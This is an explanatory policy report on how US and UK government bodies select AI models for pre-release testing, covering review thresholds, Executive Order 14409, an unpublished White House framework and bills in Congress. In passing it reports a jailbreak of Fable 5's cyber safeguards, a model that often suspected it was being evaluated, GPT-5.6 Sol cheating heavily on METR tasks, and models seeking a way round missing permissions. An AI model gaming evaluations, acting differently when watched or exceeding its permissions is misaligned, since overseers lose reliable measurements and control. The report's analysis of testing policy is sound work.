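# Which AI models should governments test before release? Review thresholds and models that fall short of a capability jump

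## How governments choose which AI models to test before release

Pre-release testing is the examination of an AI model by a government body before the developer releases it to customers. The United States and the United Kingdom both test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and they concentrate on the most capable ones. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 matches its flagship, Fable, on most tasks at a price 20 per cent lower, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Sol and Luna are faster, cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month. These releases raised the practical question of whether a government that has tested a flagship also needs to test cheaper models that come close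 to it.

The frontier is the highest level of capability among the AI models released so far, and a capability jump is a large rise above that level. An incremental model improves little or not at all on the best model already released. Some incremental models are slightly more capable than any earlier model. Others are behind the frontier, less capable overall than a model customers can already get, and sell because they are cheaper or faster. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The usual reason for not testing either kind of incremental model is that its marginal risk looks small.

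It is not always obvious which kind one is looking at. That depends on the reference point, the earlier model or score against which someone measures the improvement. Sol and Luna sit below Astra in OpenAI's own range. OpenAI also claimed that they handle tasks substantially better than Anthropic's top models, so a buyer who takes Anthropic's range as the reference point would call them a step up. (Both comparisons come from a company with something to sell.)

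Testers still have things to examine in a model that falls short of a capability jump. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same safeguards as Fable in cybersecurity, biology and AI model design. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model. In this case, the system passes requests that look risky to an older, weaker model. Testing Fable would only partly show whether this arrangement works with Opus 5.5. Anthropic also acknowledged signs that Opus 5.5 often suspected it was being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

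### Who tests, and with what access

In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It has been called CAISSI since October 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI is not a regulator, so it does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye pointed out. Developers let it test their models voluntarily.

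Much of the work consists of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can carry out or assist a specific harmful act, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. CAISI examines cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. AISI examines these risks too, along with the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A tester might set the model security puzzles, or give it a piece of software and see whether it can find the vulnerabilities.

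Government testers get more access to a model than customers do. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and AISI's researchers likewise remove many of the restrictions found in public versions. Testers need these versions because a model's refusal to write an exploit does not show whether it could write one. Finding out takes elicitation, which means using the effort, tools and run-time compute that bring out a model's best performance in a test. CAISI can also test in classified environments, and it brings in specialists from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

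Testing a model without its safeguards measures its raw ability, while testing the finished product also measures how well the safeguards work. The difference matters for incremental models because a new model can have the same raw ability as an earlier one but much weaker safeguards. A government that tests only for new ability would have no reason to test the new model, even if it were the one attackers could use.

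### Selection by agreement

Until June 2026, American testing depended entirely on agreements with the companies. On 5 May, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and had renegotiated their terms, so every major American developer was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total is not limited to pre-release tests, because the agreements also cover assessment after release.

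NIST's announcement gives no rule for how CAISI picked those models. It includes no benchmark score, no figure for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators count in FLOP), and nothing about improvement over earlier models. CAISI and the companies presumably chose the models through discussion. That can work with five developers who want to cooperate, though CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

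### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It introduced a threshold, the measured value at which a model becomes subject to review. In section 3, which covers testing, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days to set up a review process. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

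The agencies must first develop and maintain a classified benchmark to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording is slightly unclear about whether this means setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside could catch the agency's errors if the same official sets and applies the standard.

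The order then sets up a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will see the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public launch may be much later. The month before, Trump had abandoned a draft with a 90-day window, and a still earlier version would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

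The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models, including frontier models. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates, although bills in Congress would go further.

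The order designates models based on their cyber capability, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets it the same way. A model that made a large advance in biology but none in hacking would therefore not qualify. The order also doesn't compare models with earlier ones, so an incremental model could qualify, such as a cheap one that breaks into networks only as well as an earlier flagship.

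### The restrictions of June 2026

Government agencies had until 1 August to define the review threshold, but officials restricted two groups of models in June without waiting for it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern.

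As Anthropic understood it, officials believed they knew of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as identifying software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

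Fable 5 was already on sale, so this was not pre-release testing. It is still evidence of how governments select models, because it is a rare public case of the government singling out models by name. If Anthropic's account is right, the trigger was a weakness in the safeguards of a very capable model, and nobody had to show that the model improved on its predecessor by any given amount. A US official confirmed the directive but not the reason for it.

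Two weeks later, OpenAI had three models ready in its GPT-5.6 series and showed them to the government before launch. At the government's request, it first previewed them with a small group of partners whose names the government knew. The government approved access customer by customer during the preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions (Quartz, 2026). Quartz reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, had drawn scrutiny for capabilities including coding, biology and cybersecurity, a wider range than the order's cyber benchmark covers. Quartz considered the restricted rollout to go beyond the voluntary review Trump had signed. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that it should not "become the long-term default".

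The other two models in the series, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, don't sound like capability jumps. Terra performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was the company's cheapest model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Both went into the same limited preview as Sol, so the American government has held up incremental models at least once. This may not have been deliberate. OpenAI presented the three models as one series with one launch plan, and officials worried about Sol may simply have included the other two in the same request.

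### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order's deadline fell at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but did not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff-level meetings with industry followed the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details.

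Most public information about the framework's scope comes from *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Three unnamed people told the reporters that the framework concentrates on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) also described a hands-off approach to open models. Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington.

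That exemption depends on how the developer distributes a model, not on how dangerous the model is. If the anonymous accounts are correct, the process would cover a closed model that scores above the NSA's cyber threshold but not an open-weight model with the same score. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet offer the advanced capabilities of the leading American ones. The exemption therefore excludes a large share of the models behind the frontier without anyone having to decide whether they need testing.

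Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan also found that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that the big companies received. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only. The June restrictions give that charge some weight, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its flagship model for nineteen days may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

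### "Capability jumps" and "every new frontier model"

Two official statements from September 2026 come closest to describing how each government chooses, and they point in different directions.

In Britain, AISI director Henry de Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships with developers "enable us to test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

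This is not much of a selection rule. De Zoete was defending his institute's access and had no need to set out criteria, and saying that AISI tests one kind of model does not rule out testing others. He did not say how large a rise counts as a jump. "Industry-wide" could mean a rise over the best model from any company, or a new level that several companies have reached at about the same time. Still, the phrase suggests that AISI focuses on models that advance the frontier, and that a cheaper near-copy of Astra would be a low priority.

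The American statement came from a senior official whom Politico did not name. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, and the official explained that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". On its face, this is broader than de Zoete's phrase, since a model can be new and near the frontier without a jump in capability. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects the request with the releases of 22 September. If that is right, American officials wanted to test models that a jump-based rule would skip, and to do so before AISI did.

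The official's remark supports only limited conclusions, because the official was explaining which government goes first and did not define "frontier". The order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", whose definition is classified. There is no evidence that the official meant the same thing by "frontier", and neither the remark nor the order makes a capability jump the trigger for American review.

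The request caused more trouble in London than the wording did. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy, whereas the American official had described it as standing practice. Mythos 5.1 had already become the first Anthropic model that AISI could not examine before release. De Zoete told Byrne this was because Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States.

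On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, so the confirmation on record comes from the British side. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Whatever rule AISI would like to follow, it can choose only among the models that American companies, and at times the American government, let it see.

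### What remains secret in December 2026

The August framework was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covered. No later publication is known. On 3 December, Trump's AI task force met companies to discuss a separate arrangement, the White House accord of 29 September, under which the signatories police themselves. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by a board committee by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CNA's account of the meeting does not mention pre-release testing.

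So the public does not know the benchmark, the qualifying score, or which models have reached it. For incremental models, the most important unknown is whether the threshold is absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, and any model above it qualifies, whatever came before. A relative threshold is a given improvement over a reference point, such as the best model already released. Suppose the NSA had set an absolute threshold at what the best models could do in June 2026. Cheaper models would cross it too as they caught up, and within a year or so the list of covered models might be longer than the government has staff to test. Under a relative threshold the list would stay short, but it would leave out a model that only equals last year's most dangerous one.

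The order's threshold seems to be absolute, since the order describes it in terms of cyber capability and doesn't mention improvement. But the agencies have to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, and they could raise the threshold each time a stronger flagship model appears. It would then work much like a relative threshold. No public document shows whether the NSA has raised it this way.

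The order lets developers ask where a model stands, and the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Outsiders have no similar way to find out. De Mooy argues that they could have one without any loss of security. Export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She suggests that officials could similarly publish a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, and keep the tests themselves secret.

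## The case for testing only models that move the frontier

A public screen like the one De Mooy proposes needs a threshold for which models to test. The narrowest option is to test only models that move the frontier and leave the rest to their developers.

American and British officials have described choices close to this one but said little about their reasons. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the White House's focus on top-tier American products against the background of two conflicting aims. The administration wants to keep ever more powerful AI from creating unsustainable security risks, but it doesn't want rules so heavy that the United States loses the technology race to Beijing. In Britain, a Cabinet Office spokesperson promised in September that the country would "continue to test the most advanced models", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1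 from UK safety testing body*. In October, Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, "to identify risks early", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Neither government has ruled out testing weaker models, and most of the arguments for a narrow rule come from companies and commentators.

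### The marginal-risk argument

When a stronger model is already on sale, releasing a weaker one adds almost nothing to the danger, provided the stronger model's safeguards are no harder to get past. An attacker who wants help breaking into a network can already use the stronger model and has no reason to switch. Officials who have examined the stronger model would also learn little from testing the weaker one, because they already know the worst that either could do.

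Anthropic made a similar argument in June, during the dispute over Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the company said that the jailbreak at issue, which Amazon had reportedly found, gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did. Officials lifted the restrictions only after Anthropic built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. It is unclear whether they rejected the argument or doubted that other models gave as much help.

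The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they are hard to meet. The existing, stronger model must be as easy to get, as cheap to use and as lightly guarded as the new one. The new model must also be weaker in every dangerous field, not just on average.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. An attacker has $1,000 to spend. The stronger model costs $1 per attempt, its safeguards let 2 per cent of attempts through, and half of those produce a working attack, so the attacker gets 10 working attacks. The table gives the results for a new model under different assumptions, and the last column shows how many working attacks the attacker gains by switching to it.

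| Assumption about the new model | Attempts for $1,000 | Share past the safeguards | Share of those that work | Working attacks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 6 | 0 |
| Its safeguards are weaker | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 30 | 20 |
| It costs a quarter as much | 4,000 | 2% | 30% | 24 | 14 |
| The attacker cannot get the stronger model | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 6 | 6 |
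| It is better in the attacker's field | 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 12 | 2 |

In the middle three rows, the new model is less capable than the old one, but the attacker still gains from its release. The sizes of the gains depend entirely on the invented figures. For example, a lower price would not help an attacker who is short of time rather than money.

Only some of the premises hold for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its cyber safeguards as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1, so an attacker would gain little on that front by choosing Opus 5.5 instead. But Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Fable and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), costs 40 per cent less to run than its direct predecessor, Opus 5. And when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often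 than any other model in the comparison, which leaves more of them for the production filters to block.

All of these facts came from testing Opus 5.5 itself, and nobody can know that a model is weaker in every dangerous field until somebody has tested it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks. So the marginal-risk argument may excuse a government from repeating a developer's tests, but it doesn't justify skipping tests altogether.

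The argument is stronger for the smallest models. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, says that a small model "can't really independently conduct cybersecurity work" today, though he allows that this could change (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, 2026).

### Scarce testers, delays and small developers

Even if an incremental model carries some added risk, a government might have better uses for its testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people worldwide to evaluate frontier AI safety. They report that assessors choose which systems to examine partly by expected risk and partly by how much they would learn. Assessors would learn little from a near-copy of a model they have already tested.

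Even a narrow test takes time. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and ran five tasks. It mainly wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it called the result preliminary. A government that also wanted to examine hacking, biology and safeguards would need more people or more days.

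Developers worry more about launch schedules. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) points out that companies plan launches months in advance around product releases and customer deployments, so a review of up to 30 days can disrupt their plans. Routine releases also come close together. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so full-length reviews of both would have overlapped. Thirty days is the maximum, though. The government let OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 publicly about two weeks after the limited preview began, following more testing and meetings with officials, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

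OpenAI complained during that preview that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others who need them, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access*. This is mostly a complaint about delaying flagships, which a frontier rule would still do. Delaying an incremental model harms customers less, because they can already buy something about as good and mainly miss out on the lower price while they wait. Supporters of a narrow rule therefore can't argue that the lower price matters a great deal to honest customers without accepting that it probably matters to some attackers as well.

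The burden on smaller developers is a better argument for restraint. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet told TechTarget that established companies can absorb a review more easily because they have more resources and mature security programmes. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to undergo even a light audit might decide not to launch a product at all. Testing only frontier models would spare most such companies, because few of them set capability records. The think tank Third Way fears more broadly that oversight run as a "punitive dragnet" would slow the government's own learning, drive innovation elsewhere and help China.

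But some large companies are also behind the frontier. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described large developers that closely follow the leaders, or publish open-weight models, as less consistent in letting outsiders assess their work, and named Meta, Mistral and xAI. (xAI has since signed an agreement with CAISI.) A rule written to protect start-ups would also exempt these much richer companies' incremental models.

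### The value of early warning

A government that tests a model before release learns what the model can do before attackers can use it, which gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders don't get that time if a model already on the market has the same capability, so early warning is most useful when the capability is new.

American officials want early access so that they can identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the tools are widely deployed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A columnist at Semafor goes further and argues that the real use of the American guidelines is to give the government "a head start on what's coming". On this view there is little prospect of certifying any model as safe, but officials can learn things that help with both cyber defence and cyber offence. If review is a way of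 gathering intelligence, a model that does nothing new has little to offer. (The offensive half of that benefit goes to the government, and it doesn't obviously make the public any safer.)

The best evidence for the head start comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. R&D World reports that Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Across roughly 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws. Glasswing was a restricted release, not a government test, but Trump's June order follows a similar sequence, with government review first and trusted partners next.

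Early warning is a reason to test any model that improves on what attackers can already get, including some that fall short of the best model in a restricted programme. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview, the version then in the restricted Glasswing programme, on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine, while using about a third as much output. Sol didn't set a record, but most people couldn't use Mythos Preview, so a general launch of Sol would have put that level of ability in many more hands.

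### How wide a class is "frontier"?

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, defines "frontier model" much more broadly than supporters of a narrow rule would want. Its *Our mission* defines the term as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", based on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

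A new model therefore only has to beat models that are at least a year old to count as a frontier model. Suppose the best of these older models scores 60 on a set of tests and today's best model scores 90. A new model that scores 65 would qualify despite being far behind the leader. GPT-5.6 Terra, which roughly equalled the recent GPT-5.5, would probably qualify too. A restricted model such as Mythos doesn't raise the threshold, because it isn't widely deployed.

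The Forum made the class wide on purpose, because it uses the definition to decide who can join and wanted to include more organisations than those whose models currently set records. Brundage and colleagues adopt a similar definition for audits, covering systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They also warn that, under any definition of this kind, a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope. A government that promised to test "frontier models" in the Forum's sense would be committing to test many incremental ones.

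If governments review only models that set records, somebody has to establish whether a model has set one. METR tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, explains that the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, so under a strict frontier rule officials might have had no reason to hold Sol back on those grounds.

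### The moving line

The most serious problem with a frontier rule is that the frontier moves. Once a released model has an alarming capability, later models with the same capability pass without review because they no longer stand out. In spring 2026 Anthropic was holding Mythos-class models back from general release until it had stronger safeguards. By 22 September it was selling Opus 5.5 to ordinary customers, and it reported that the model equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. On that evidence, a government looking only for jumps in cyber capability could reasonably have skipped it.

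The frontier can move even between releases. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests on two cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small, undefended company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, and solved the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI remarked that notable capability jumps do not always require a new model release. A government that tests each model only once might therefore compare the next model with an outdated result.

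Supporters of a frontier rule can reply that the first review of a new level of capability provides most of the benefit. Officials then know what to expect from that level, and defenders have acted on the warning. Later models, whoever builds them, can't exploit the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox. This argument is good for software that updates itself, weaker for a hospital running old, unpatched programs, and weaker still in biology, where there is no equivalent of a software update.

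The reply also holds only if the first review took place. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. If it skipped a later model because that model only equalled Mythos 5.1, the institute would be relying on tests by Anthropic or the American government.

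## The case for testing every model above a fixed level of danger

A government can set an absolute threshold at some level of danger, such as the ability to guide a hacker of ordinary skill through an attack on a hospital, and test every model that reaches it. It then doesn't need to compare new models with earlier ones, so it doesn't depend on earlier reviews, its own or anyone else's.

The argument is that an attacker needs only enough help to succeed, and more help adds little. If one company's flagship model gives enough help, so does another company's cheaper model with the same skill, and the attacker can pick whichever is easier to misuse.

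Each extra model above the level also raises the chance that at least one is released with a serious hole in its safeguards. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent for each model, independent of the others. With ten such models, the chance that at least one has a hole is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty it is 64 per cent. The real chances are probably linked, because developers copy each other's methods. That makes a hole somewhere less likely than these figures suggest, but it also means several models may fail at once.

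A second model that attackers can misuse adds little danger while the first is still open to misuse, which is an argument for testing only the frontier. But developers do fix these weaknesses. Once Anthropic had built its system for blocking jailbreaks on Fable 5, any model with similar skills and no such system became more attractive to attackers than before.

Officials exempt a model on the day of its release, but people may use it for years, and the stronger model that justified the exemption may not stay on sale. Fable 5 was off the market for nineteen days in June. During that time, a model that officials had exempted because Fable 5 was stronger would have been much closer to the most capable model an attacker could get.

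### Five ways an incremental model can be risky

Weaker safeguards are the most obvious way a model can be more dangerous without being more capable. Cheap models are especially prone to them because safeguards cost money to run. Suppose a filter costs 5 cents per task. That is 5 per cent of the price of a flagship model at $1 per task, but half the price of a budget model at 10 cents. The budget model's developer therefore has a strong reason to use a lighter filter or check only some requests. A small company may also have no one assigned to attack the model before launch. Officials can discover either problem only by testing the budget model itself.

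A low price creates a separate risk by making unreliable attacks practical. If one attempt in a hundred works, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Those attempts cost $3,000 at $10 each, or $300 at $1 each. Cheap models also spread further. Other companies build them into their products, and the original developer may then see little of who is using the model or what they are asking it to do. Price matters much less for biological weapons, since laboratory work costs far more than the model.

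Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's control. Users can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't withdraw it. If officials miss a flaw in a closed model, they can ask the company to fix it the following week, but with an open-weight model, the test before release is the only one that can change the outcome. Officials also need to test an open-weight model differently, by retraining it themselves and measuring what it can do afterwards, because some user will retrain it too.

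American proposals treat these models very differently. The White House's August framework reportedly exempts them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill for an evaluation programme at the Energy Department would prohibit developers from releasing a covered model, open-source or not, unless they complied with the programme. Neither proposal does much about models from developers outside American reach. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of software that agencies buy. This might protect the agencies, but attackers could still download the models.

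A modest overall score can also hide one dangerous skill. For example, the leading model might score 80 out of 100 in each of ten fields, while a new model scores 60 in nine of them and 95 in virology. The new model's average would be only 63.5, even though it was better at virology than any other model on the market. A frontier rule could deal with this by measuring the frontier separately in each dangerous field, but officials would then have to test a model in those fields before they knew whether the rule covered it.

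Finally, a model can behave worse than another that is equally capable. When they lack permission for a step, one may stop while the other looks for a way round. The marginal-risk argument is weakest here because it assumes an attacker who picks the best available tool, whereas accidents happen to ordinary customers. The number of accidents depends on how much those customers use the model. At one unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks, a flagship that handles a million tasks a day produces ten such actions a day, and a cheaper model with ten times the use produces a hundred.

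Officials also can't safely assume that a new model will behave like the last one. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, says of AI models that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)).

A rule based on capability jumps can also let small gains accumulate untested. If officials compare each model only with the one before it, they may exempt every release in a long series. The final model could then be far more capable than the last one they tested, though nobody decided to exempt so large a gain. Under a fixed level, a model requires testing once it crosses the line, however many releases its developer took to get there.

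### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to replace the voluntary review in Trump's June order with a compulsory one. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other designated officials.

According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about its training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That covers more than the cyber benchmark in Trump's order, but it doesn't obviously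 include bad behaviour by the model itself.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. This would give officials a practical reason to test a near-copy of a model they already know. They might learn nothing new about its raw ability, but if its safeguards were weak, they could require better ones before launch. Under a voluntary review without a veto, they could only request them.

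How closely the bill follows the case for a fixed level depends on how it defines "covered", which MeriTalk doesn't report. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* describes reviews of "the most powerful AI models" before developers release new versions, which suggests that a model could qualify without a capability jump. But "most powerful" could mean every model above a set level or only the top few at any given time. Under the second reading, a budget model with last year's hacking skills would drop out of review as stronger models appeared.

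The words "substantial modifications" leave another gap, because small changes can also accumulate within a single product. A developer might update a model every few weeks, with no single update large enough to count, and after a year the model could differ greatly from the one the NSA saw. The regulations could address this by comparing each update with the version the NSA last examined.

Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government in this work because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Their lack of clearances is a good reason for the government to run the most sensitive tests. The capacity argument is weaker, because the government is also short of testers and would need more of them under a bill that covers more models.

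### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, which developers would need approval to release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluations and could block dangerous models. Two rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, share that basic structure.

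Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That claim fits the handling of GPT-5.6 better than the June order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Schiff thinks voluntary commitments can't last because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that in October he spoke of "too much of a collective action problem" across the industry. This applies to incremental models at least as much as to flagships. A company that sells a near-copy of a rival's product competes largely on price and speed, and a thorough safety test adds expense and delay. Besides release tests, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors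 at all AI companies.

Schiff's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the models he has in mind as both "most advanced" and "most dangerous". A cheap open-weight model that can help with a biological attack may well be among the most dangerous even though it isn't among the most advanced. If the law required a model to be both, it would work much like a frontier rule that also required a licence.

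### Other definitions in Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework comes closer to a fixed level. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she wants federal standards for AI systems "capable of causing catastrophic harm", a description that doesn't compare them with other models. She also wants independent audits before release and continuous testing by government and outside experts. Her list of harms includes loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing environments, so it covers bad behaviour by AI systems themselves as well as misuse. Representative Pramila Jayapal would likewise require federal approval for "high-risk" systems before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

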